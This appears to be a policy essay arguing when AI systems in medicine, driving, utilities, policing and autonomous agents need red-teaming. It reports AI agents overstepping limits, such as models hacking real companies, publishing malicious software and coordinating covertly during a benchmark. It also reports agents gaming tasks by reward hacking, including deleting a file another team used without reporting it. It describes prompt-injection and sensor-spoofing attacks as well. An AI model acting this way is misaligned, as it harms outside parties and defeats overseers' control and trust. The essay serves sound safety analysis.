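The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already expects some attack testing of medical devices. Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-capable devices to provide reasonable assurance before sale that the devices are secure. In its guidance, the FDA asks for threat models, tests with deliberately malformed inputs, and penetration tests, along with details of who did the testing and for how long. The agency also reviews evidence that the device works, which for AI usually includes its accuracy on patient data. This mix is sensible for software that reads chest X-rays, because the images are all of one kind and come from the hospital's own machines, so accuracy on a representative sample is the main concern.

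These rules are less effective for chatbots. US law defines a medical device by its intended use, so a general-purpose chatbot that its developer does not market for diagnosis or treatment normally does not need FDA review, even if many patients consult it. Even when a chatbot does count as a device, ordinary penetration testers may concentrate on the software around the model.

Test results for one wording of a prompt may not hold for another. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that small changes in language, missing context or subtle contradictions can greatly change a medical model's diagnosis or treatment advice. It also notes that most medical red-teaming covers a single area or uses a small set of prompts. A hospital therefore can't assume that published research has tested its intended use.

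### Cars that misread the road

Regulators mostly use scenarios to test AI in cars, which ranges from lane-keeping and emergency braking to driverless taxis. UN Regulation 157, which Europe and Japan apply to cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane, includes track tests in which another vehicle cuts in, or the car in front moves aside to reveal a stationary obstacle. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to test their cybersecurity defences before approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal regulators rely heavily on crash reports and recalls.

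Scenario tests suit driving because engineers know many of the ways traffic goes wrong. In a simulator, they can test thousands of combinations of speed and gap for a vehicle cutting in front of the car, or have a program search for the combination the car handles worst. This search is adversarial even though it doesn't assume that anyone wants to fool the car.

Other researchers assume that someone wants to fool the driving system. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) lists stickers, shadows, light and leaves among the things that have made AI misread traffic signs. Many of the attacks in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) require inside knowledge of the model, although several that use shadows, lasers or projected light do not.

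Most of this research tests attacks on academic models rather than cars on sale. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites an exception by Ningfei Wang and colleagues, who tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it.

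Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign from the model in 90% of camera frames, and the car examines 30 frames as it approaches. If the car remembers any sign it detects, it will miss this one only if the model fails in all 30 frames. That would happen 4% of the time if the frames were independent (0.9 to the power of 30). Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be higher, but testing the model alone would still exaggerate the danger. This memory also makes it easier to fool the car with a fake sign, because the model may need to detect it only briefly.

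An attacker can also make cars miss a stop sign by removing it, which would affect human drivers too. Most of the budget for testing sign recognition should therefore go to scenario tests. A shorter exercise with stickers, projectors and fake signs should use the complete vehicle, to show whether the memory helps or hurts. A driverless taxi that takes spoken instructions needs a different test, because passengers can say anything to it.

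### Power, water and factories

Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes, such as the valves in a waterworks. Nine agencies from seven countries issued guidance on adding AI to it (NSA, 2025). Their guidance, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by CISA, ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cybersecurity centre) and their partners, describes most of the AI near the machinery as predictive models that spot odd sensor readings, balance loads or estimate when a part will fail. Operators mostly use language models in their business offices, sometimes on data from the plant.

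The worst outcomes in this sector are blackouts, explosions and unsafe water, but many of its AI systems could not cause them directly. The guidance gives the example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the main risk it lists is that the operator replaces equipment too early. Engineers can test such a model on several years of records and count the failures it missed and the false alarms it raised. In a control room, a detector that wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of one-minute intervals produces about 14 false alarms a day, and the staff will soon ignore it. Engineers can discover this problem by running the detector for a few weeks of ordinary operation.

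The agencies recommend testing in stages, first on equipment built for the purpose, then on a realistic copy with real hardware attached, and only then in the live plant. They also recommend AI red-teaming, but list it among ways to monitor a system rather than in their advice on testing before use.

The guidance is voluntary, but some related rules are binding. Under North American grid standards, operators of the most important control systems must probe them for vulnerabilities at least every 36 months, and before adding most kinds of new equipment. US water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the resilience of their electronic systems every five years, but the assessment does not have to include a test attack. Neither rule specifies how to test an AI model.

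Some models in this sector do need to be tested with attacks, especially those that look for intruders. In 2020, Alessandro Erba and colleagues studied a detector that had learned how sensor readings normally relate to each other at a water distribution test plant in Singapore, and that raised an alarm when the readings broke this pattern. They showed that an intruder who falsified readings from 4 of the plant's 82 sensors could cut the share of anomalies detected from 68% to 12%.

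Replaying old readings worked much less well. Unless the intruder controlled almost all the sensors, the replayed values disagreed with the genuine ones and set off more alarms. In the successful attack, the intruder had to calculate false readings that agreed with the genuine ones.

The experiment is several years old, and a test plant is simpler than a city's water supply. Still, it shows why past data can't establish how well a detector resists an intruder who adapts to it. The detector's performance on known attacks looked tolerable, but it collapsed when an intruder tried to appear normal.

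For most other AI in a plant, design can reduce the need for red-teaming. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend sending data out of the control network without giving the AI a way back in, and keeping conventional controls ready to take over. They add that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. An operator who follows this advice can test the setup by switching the AI off and seeing whether the plant keeps running safely. If the operator instead lets a language model adjust the pumps, that control is itself a reason to red-team the model.

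### Faces, scores and police reports

The United States has no equivalent of the FDA for criminal justice, so no national regulator has to approve software before a police department buys it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology does test face-recognition products, and by early 2025, 15 states had laws on how police may use them.

British police search about 19 million custody photographs for faces from CCTV, phones and doorbells, roughly 25,000 times a month. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the algorithm they use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests reports that the algorithm returned a match in over 99% of searches when the right person was in the database, but was more likely to return innocent people from some demographic groups than from others.

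Quinn, a reporter for the technology news site DIGIT, puts the false positive rates at 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. These rates are the share of searches that return a candidate when the person sought is not in the database. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, the figures come from a lower setting of the software, so they do not describe its performance at every setting.

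The National Physical Laboratory (2025) found that the rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. It found this without attacking the algorithm, by following an international standard for biometric testing and using a Metropolitan Police dataset. A red team could have spent months on disguises and doctored photographs without noticing the difference.

The main problem was that the results came late and police resisted acting on them, which a better test would not have solved. Police upgraded the search tool in 2021, but the government did not commission the tests until winter 2023. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police had known about the bias for over a year and that forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

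The government has since bought a replacement. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the new algorithm has settings at which it is highly accurate and shows no significant demographic variation. The National Physical Laboratory has also assessed a product that scans faces from live cameras, as Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* explains.

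Police photographs are often dark or blurred. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) measured how much this affects facial recognition. They used synthetic faces so they could degrade the same image in small steps. In each run, they searched a gallery of 167 faces for 167 people, about half of whom were in it. They varied contrast, brightness, blur, pose and resolution, and repeated the experiment 256 times.

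Blur and low resolution made the algorithm miss more people who were in the gallery. False matches were much rarer and peaked when the images were close to their original quality. Error rates were highest for Black women, though still lower than those of many traditional forensic methods.

The main weakness of the experiment is its small size. If each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search of 167 faces would produce a false match about 0.02% of the time, while a search of 19 million would produce 19 false matches on average. Police would need stricter settings for the larger database, and they would need to test at that scale to choose them.

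This method is still a better first test for face search than an attack. The testers knew which five things to vary, so they could measure each one at every level and draw a curve. A police force can use that curve to set a cut-off for images too poor to search, which it could not do with a collection of photographs that fooled the algorithm. Red-teamers could take on the narrower job of checking whether officers can get the match they want by editing the photograph, a kind of manipulation that Cuellar and colleagues say tests of the algorithm alone do not address.

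Recidivism scores, which estimate whether someone will reoffend, often give testers even less to attack. One widely used US tool for decisions about release before trial, the Public Safety Assessment, adds up points for nine factors, such as age and earlier failures to appear in court. No factor has more than three levels, so there are at most 19,683 combinations (3 to the power of 9), and a computer can list the score for every one. But testers need records of what happened to past defendants to find out whether people with high scores reoffend more often in the county that uses the tool.

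The same records can be used to audit a score for bias. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, using data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants had been rated higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The developer replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both findings can be true when the groups have different overall rates of recorded reoffending. A court has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and attacking the software would not help it decide.

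Even a simple risk score can be open to attack if a language model supplies its inputs. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns of bias when language models fill in offenders' risk-assessment forms. The score would then be biased even if the formula added up the answers correctly. If the model reads letters and interview notes to complete the form, a defendant or a hostile witness could also write something to influence its answers. The language model would therefore need red-teaming, even though the scoring formula would not.

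Software that drafts police reports is the most exposed of these systems. Draft One, from the police supplier Axon, transcribes an officer's body-camera audio and writes a report for the officer to edit. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, say hundreds of US departments already use it. They explain that nearly all convictions come from guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account used to resolve a case.

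In October 2026, Australia's ABC News reported an error by Draft One. The tool wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although she had said on the recording that there had been no threats. An officer noticed the mistake while trying the tool on a past case. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes an error that was easier to spot. The software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because it had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background.

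Replaying old recordings would reveal many mistakes like these. A red team would ask what someone at the scene could do on purpose. If a film can get into a report by accident, a suspect could play a recording of an invented confession or describe aloud an attack that never happened. Draft One would have trouble detecting this because, according to the digital-rights group EFF, it processes the audio but not the video.

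Axon relies on officers to correct the draft, but reading it may change what they remember. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident, then tested the effect of an AI-generated report a day later. Errors in such reports could distort people's memory of the incident. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, by the same team, reports that active review gave only partial protection. The participants had only read about the incident, so an officer who was there might be less affected.

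Most police departments could not red-team this software themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, about three quarters of US agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and so very few IT staff. They can't rely on published tests either. The ACLU of Oregon, a civil-liberties group, says that no independent evaluation supports what vendors tell police about these products. Utah and California require police to disclose when AI drafted a report, according to the Kiowa County Press. This helps defence lawyers know which reports to check for errors, but by then an error may already have contributed to a charge.

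### When another test is better

The sector indicates how serious a failure could be. Two other questions help decide whether an attack is the right way to find failures: can someone with a reason to mislead the system influence its input, and can testers cover the likely inputs without an attack? The table applies both questions to the systems above.

| System | Who could mislead it? | Can ordinary tests cover the inputs? | Where most testing effort should go |
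|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism score based on court records | Almost nobody | Yes | Validation and a bias audit |
| Police face search | People in disguise, officers who edit images | Mostly | Accuracy and bias tests at full scale |
| Generator maintenance model | Few people, if data flows only outwards | Mostly | Trials on past failures |
| Intrusion detector in a waterworks | The intruder | No | Attacks on a test plant |
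| Traffic-sign recognition | Vandals | Partly | Scenarios, with some physical attacks |
| Clinical chatbot | Users, and anyone whose documents it reads | No | Clinical validation, then attacks |
| Police report writer | Anyone near the microphone | No | Replays of past cases, then attacks |

Many of the systems that need adversarial testing are language models, because people can write anything to them. But the intrusion detector takes only numerical input and needs testing just as much, so a rule limited to language models would not cover it.

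If a chatbot gives unsafe advice in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, its developer should fix those answers before red-teaming it. Otherwise, red-teaming would use up experts' time, and the developer would learn little beyond what the ordinary questions had already shown.

The sector affects how much red-teaming a system needs. For an app that suggests recipes, it might be enough to show that attacks of one kind succeed less than 1% of the time, which takes about 300 attempts that all fail. For a chatbot that advises on drug doses, a hospital might want a limit of 0.1%, which takes about 3,000. Either result covers only the kind of attack the testers tried.

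The sector also affects which attacks are worth trying. Srivastava and colleagues note that an attack success rate for a banking chatbot can mislead if the testers' prompts have nothing to do with banking. By the same logic, a medical red team needs someone who knows which drugs are dangerous in pregnancy, because a general security tester might pass a polite, confident answer that could be fatal.

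### Do sector regulators already cover this?

Medical-device makers could reasonably object that they already have to satisfy the FDA, and carmakers could object that they already test their defences under UN rules. A separate duty to red-team AI would make them pay for a second review, perhaps by people who know less about medicine or brakes. This objection is strong for narrow systems such as an X-ray reader, where a second AI review would probably add less than a larger clinical trial.

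The case for relying on clinical validation and penetration testing is weaker for systems with open-ended inputs. Clinical validation works when testers can draw a sample that resembles future use. Penetration testing works best when the weakness is a software flaw that someone can find and fix. A chatbot that gives harmful advice when shown a forged guideline may pass both tests, since it answers honest patients well and its code has no bug. The models that Lee and colleagues tested gave harmful advice in only 3.7% of conversations until someone added false evidence.

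This is a reason for regulators to add adversarial tests to their existing reviews, rather than for governments to build a parallel system. FDA reviewers can already judge whether a recommended dose is dangerous. They could ask the maker of a clinical chatbot to submit adversarial test results in the same application as the clinical evidence. Those tests would cover the complete product, including the documents it retrieves.

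That solution works only for products that already face a review. It would not cover a general-purpose chatbot that patients consult about their children's fevers, or the software a small police department uses to write its reports. Those products need a testing requirement outside the sector's existing approval rules. Vendors would have to meet most of it, because neither a parent nor a department of 20 officers can run a red team.

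## When does a system's power to act on its own call for red-teaming?

A person can ignore bad advice from a chatbot, but an agent that acts on its own may do harm before anyone can step in. This can happen even outside high-risk sectors. For example, neither the EU's high-risk list nor the US federal memo would normally cover an agent that reads employees' expense receipts, compares them with company policy and sends the money. Yet someone who fools it with a forged receipt gets paid before anyone in accounts has seen the claim.

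### The parts of a consequential action

A legal trigger for red-teaming should depend on whether a system can take consequential actions, meaning ones that change something important and are hard or impossible to undo. Autonomy alone would be a poor trigger, because a thermostat also acts on its own. The danger depends on five facts that an inspector could check separately.

One consideration in deciding whether to red-team a system is what its permissions allow it to do. These matter more than its assigned task, because an agent may work with the login of the employee who set it up. For example, an assistant that tidies a shared folder may hold a password that also gives access to the payroll. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

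Another factor is how many people the system's actions can affect. A bad email to one customer can embarrass the company, but an agent that writes to the whole mailing list can send 200,000 people a false recall notice.

Whether anyone can undo a system's action depends on how much time has passed as well as on the technology. A user can restore a deleted calendar entry in seconds. A bank may be able to recall a payment made an hour ago but not one made last week, and nobody can undo the disclosure of a medical file once a stranger has read it.

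Speed can make small actions dangerous. An agent that wrongly refunds $20 once a day is a nuisance, but one that does so 50 times a minute would give away $60,000 in an hour.

The last fact to consider is whether a person approves each step before it takes effect. Reviewing steps afterwards is weaker because it can only prevent later mistakes.

| | Calendar assistant | Expenses agent | Server agent |
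|---|---|---|---|
| What may it do? | Move meetings | Pay staff | Change and delete company data |
| How far does one action reach? | One team | One bank account | Every customer |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, in seconds | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | Only from a recent backup |
| How fast does it act? | A few changes a day | Hundreds of payments an hour | Thousands of changes a minute |
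| Does a person approve first? | No | Only above $500 | No |

The calendar assistant acts without approval, but it can do so little damage that it hardly needs a red team. The expenses agent needs one because nobody checks the smaller payments, and an attacker would ask for $499 to avoid review. The server agent needs the most testing, even if nobody outside the company can send it a message.

A workable threshold is whether the agent could seriously harm someone before a person would realistically notice and stop it. The estimate has to be realistic because companies tend to count on an alert employee, who may be away from their desk.

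### Untrusted input, private data and the power to act

Changing one permission can make an agent need red-teaming when it didn't before. If the calendar assistant could also email people outside the company, a stranger might use a meeting invitation to trick it into sending them the director's private appointments.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a single session: it processes input that may be untrustworthy, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

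Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's inbox. A spam email contains hidden instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The assistant reads the spam, finds the messages and sends them. The developer can prevent the attack by letting the assistant read only email from trusted senders, giving it no access to private mail, or making the owner approve each message to a new recipient.

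This rule is useful to regulators because they can apply it to a design before anyone has attacked the system. It would have applied to the office assistant in the EchoLeak case, which read emails from outsiders, had access to internal files and could send data out.

But the rule addresses only prompt injection. Meta says it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. A server agent that takes instructions only from the company's engineers has two of the three properties, so it satisfies the rule, but it could still delete every customer's records by mistake.

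Meta also allows an agent to switch between combinations during a session. An agent could browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. A red team should attack that switch, because an instruction the agent read on a web page can remain in its working memory after the connection is gone. If the agent can still edit internal records, the attacker may be able to corrupt them without receiving a reply.

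### Is a person's approval enough?

Meta's main remedy for an agent with all three properties is human approval, and many companies would give a regulator the same answer. Under the US memo M-25-21, human approval isn't a complete answer, because an agency can classify a use as high-impact with or without human oversight.

Good evidence supports that caution. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from about 82% to 46%. The experiments on police reports by Spearing and colleagues also support that caution.

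The radiologists could see the image themselves, but someone who approves an agent's next step may see only the agent's own summary of it, which a successful attacker may have influenced. The number of requests is also a problem. Reviewing 400 requests a day at 20 seconds each would take more than two hours, and most reviewers would start clicking faster. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its approach can fail.

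A red team can measure how much protection the approval step gives. Testers would mix 20 bad payments into an ordinary week's queue without warning the reviewers. If the reviewers approve six of them, they have stopped 70%, and the company can decide whether that is good enough. An untested approval step should not exempt an agent from red-teaming.

### What attackers have achieved

The largest published experiment on attacks against agents is a month-long public contest held in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models. The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes for getting the agents to break explicit rules in 44 simulated settings. Participants got a shopping agent to buy a gun even though it had information that its user was 14 years old, and got another assistant to reveal a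 different patient's medical records.

The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and broke a rule in more than 62,000 of them, or about 3.4%. Counted by session instead, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when participants typed them to the agent directly and 27.1% of the time when participants hid them in something the agent read, such as a web page or a log file. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, as opposed to forbidden text or leaks, with success rates of 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for hidden ones.

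That gap is the best evidence for treating agents differently from chatbots. A tester who only chats with an agent would miss the attack route that worked almost nine times as often at getting it to take forbidden actions.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the most effective attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules after a single attempt, and most broke nearly all of them within 10. These attacks had already beaten at least one model, so the figures apply to an attacker with a good collection of attacks rather than to an average attacker. But attackers share what works, and an attack that beat one of the tougher models usually beat the weaker ones too.

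More capable models were not reliably harder to fool. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly more robust. A red-teaming rule should therefore not exempt an agent just because it runs on one of the best models available.

All those models are now old, and the tools were simulated, so no attack had to get past a real bank's fraud checks. Newer results are better but still not reassuring. Gray Swan, the security start-up that hosted the contest, has held many others since. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, lists 5.7 million attempts in the November 2026 contest, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against the hardest model to 11.4% against the easiest. The tasks differed from those of 2025, so comparing the two contests doesn't show how much models have improved. But even at 0.3%,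 someone who made 500 independent attempts, which a computer can do quickly, would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Agents that misbehave without an attacker

Agents also cause harm when nobody is trying to fool them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

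OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 500 tasks a day could expect it to cheat on about four of them if the tasks resembled those in the test. Ordinary work probably offers fewer opportunities to cheat, so the real number may be lower.

Although this is a benchmark, not a red-teaming exercise, it suggests that red teams should try tasks where the honest route is slow or blocked and a forbidden one is open. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that an agent that cheats when little is at stake will be more dangerous when much is. That is plausible, but the benchmark measures only cheating when little is at stake.

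The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on riskier work, hacking exercises, and counted as cheating any action that left the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but all five tried, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. UK AISI treats its results as minimum figures, because the AI it used to spot cheating may have missed some.

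Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four exercises in 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In each, the model had to find hidden text on a fictional target's computer. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed which systems the model could attack. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

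Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise anyway, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers download from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

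Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first disclosed three of these cases in July. At the time, the company thought they were mostly operational failures, because the models had kept describing the internet as simulated. Researchers later reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

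Other developers had similar trouble. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes unauthorised online actions by agents in a British government evaluation. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were and what the companies changed afterwards.

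These incidents complicate the case for compulsory red-teaming because they happened during security tests. If deployment begins when a failure could first harm someone outside the test team, those exercises were deployments, and nobody had checked that the test environments were isolated. Before an agent starts a dangerous exercise, a tester should spend a few minutes trying to reach the internet from inside the environment.

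Ordinary pre-release testing had also missed the problem. Anthropic says it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated. When it built such a test afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A suitable test could therefore have found the behaviour earlier. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything and the released products have extra safeguards. But an agent that manages servers may still face a task with no permitted solution, such as repairing a database it has no authority to open.

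### Testing the whole team

Companies increasingly let agents work in groups, with one agent planning, several doing the work and another checking it. Testing one agent on its own can miss what the group will do.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject it. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

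The experiments made cheating fairly attractive. In one, Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and a third of them cheated in the first round, before there was anyone to copy. Real workplaces may give clearer instructions. But the comparison between agents that had and had not seen a cheat is strong evidence of copying, so testing a single agent can understate the risk of cheating in a group. If each of 10 agents has a 2% chance of cheating alone, there is an 18% chance that at least one does, and the other nine may then be more than 2% likely to cheat.

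A much larger group of agents caused real damage in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had discovered a way to communicate during a hacking benchmark, although OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments so that the others could learn from the results, and the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

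Few companies will run 1,200 agents, and a red team doesn't need that many. It can set up a small group of agents with the same shared files and message channels as the real system, have one agent cheat or follow an attacker's instructions, and see how far the behaviour spreads. It should also try to pass messages between agents that are supposed to be separate.

EU law may require providers to assess a team of AI agents as one system. The European Commission's draft guidelines apply their rule on linked modules to agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Suppose one agent collects job applications, another summarises them, and a third invites ten applicants to interview. The Commission would classify all three together as a recruitment system, even though the first might look clerical by itself.

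This only helps when the group has a high-risk purpose. Ten agents that pay invoices and manage servers would stay outside the high-risk class, however much damage they could do together. The wording is also easier to apply to agents that one company has linked than to agents from different companies that interact through a shared inbox.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets AI systems prescribe medicine with less and less supervision. In October 2026, the state began a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI writes initial prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions after they are made. After that,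 a doctor checks only a weekly sample.

The pilot's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months. It requires Nolla to follow the testing protocols and safeguards in its own proposal, and bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. The liability clause is valuable because it gives Nolla a financial reason to find failures early.

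An earlier Utah pilot shows what can go wrong with testing. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and human supervision is also due to loosen, with doctors eventually reviewing only 5% to 10% of renewals (The Next Web, 2026). The state's Medical Board worried about an AI authorising refills independently, and the Utah Division of Professional Licensing tried to reassure the board by explaining the pilot's safeguards in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook".

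The security company Mindgard attacked Doctronic's chatbot and got it to produce unsafe medical text. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told MedCity News (2026) that such text "doesn't authorize a prescription" and did not change how the system worked for other users. Mindgard replied that it could neither prove nor disprove that the Utah pilot used a different version of the chatbot.

Pavelle had a point about the difference between text and action, but the dispute would not have arisen if the testers had attacked the version that handles real renewals and checked whether a false renewal reached a test pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written about three months into the pilot, acknowledges that an outside red team found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the pilot's guardrails made harm to typical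 users unlikely, and it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But a medical professional still had to authorise every request then, so the record could not show how the AI would perform alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the first five months of results came from a small sample reviewed by the company's own doctors.

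For Nolla, each reduction in supervision opens the way to a different kind of failure, so each calls for different attacks.

Before the first patient uses the system, the red team should concentrate on the summary the AI gives the doctor. The doctor will catch many bad prescriptions, but only if the summary contains the facts that matter. Testers could mention a pregnancy in passing during a long complaint about skin products and check whether it appears in the summary. They could also try to obtain another patient's records, since the doctor's approval of prescriptions doesn't prevent leaks.

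Before the 101st patient, the testers should assume that the patient will get the medicine before the doctor reviews the prescription. They might check whether someone the AI has refused can get a prescription by starting again and changing one answer at a time. They should also test the undo function with a deliberately wrong prescription, timing how long the doctor takes to notice it, the pharmacy to cancel it and the patient to get a warning. If a patient can collect the cream in an hour and the review takes two days, the company can't count on cancelling the prescription in time.

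Before the AI writes its 501st prescription, the testers should look for failures that a weekly sample would miss. Suppose the AI writes 300 prescriptions a week, three of them dangerous, and the doctor checks 30 at random. The doctor would miss all three about 73% of the time. Even a full review might not catch a patient who lied convincingly, because the record would look normal. The testers could use 50 test accounts in one day to try a trick that might spread on social media, and see whether anything raises an alarm.

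The earlier stages produce useful evidence about ordinary patients. If doctors found no dangerous prescription among the first 100 patients, Nolla could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 3%, or below about 0.6% after 500 such patients. Nolla could reasonably relax its checks on ordinary errors after a set number of patients. But most of those patients would have been honest, so the count is a poor basis for relaxing protection against people who want to deceive the system.

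The riskier the medicine, the larger the red-teaming exercise should be. For a few acne creams, two testers and a dermatologist could probably run all these attacks in a week. Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, where a wrong renewal could put someone in hospital, so its testers should spend much longer before doctors reduce their oversight.

### Could narrow permissions and an undo button replace red-teaming?

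Many security engineers would rather limit what an agent can do than pay people to trick it. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the 2026 incidents were mainly failures of containment, and that long-established security practices still determine the outcome. Anthropic partly agrees. It believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

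Limiting an agent's permissions should come before red-teaming it. If an expenses agent can pay only accounts that a person has approved, and no more than $200 a day, an attacker who fully compromises the model gains very little. Spending a month red-teaming such an agent would be a waste of time. A company that removes a dangerous permission should be exempt from the duty to red-team, because the exemption rewards the safest design.

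Undo functions also help in most cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from people whose agents misbehaved. An AI classifier rated 79% of the incidents as harmless or as causing recoverable losses. Another 17% took real effort or money to fix, and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. These percentages are only a rough guide, because nobody has verified the reports and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a misnamed file. But they suggest that backups and version histories would fix most of what goes wrong, though not a small share of serious incidents.

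Permissions may not restrict a system as intended. In the incidents, the people who ran the exercises thought they had cut off internet access, and they were wrong. Someone therefore has to try to break a permission before anyone relies on it. An engineer can test a simple spending limit in an afternoon, but when an agent has 40 tools, some of which can call others, finding out what it can really do is a large part of a red team's job.

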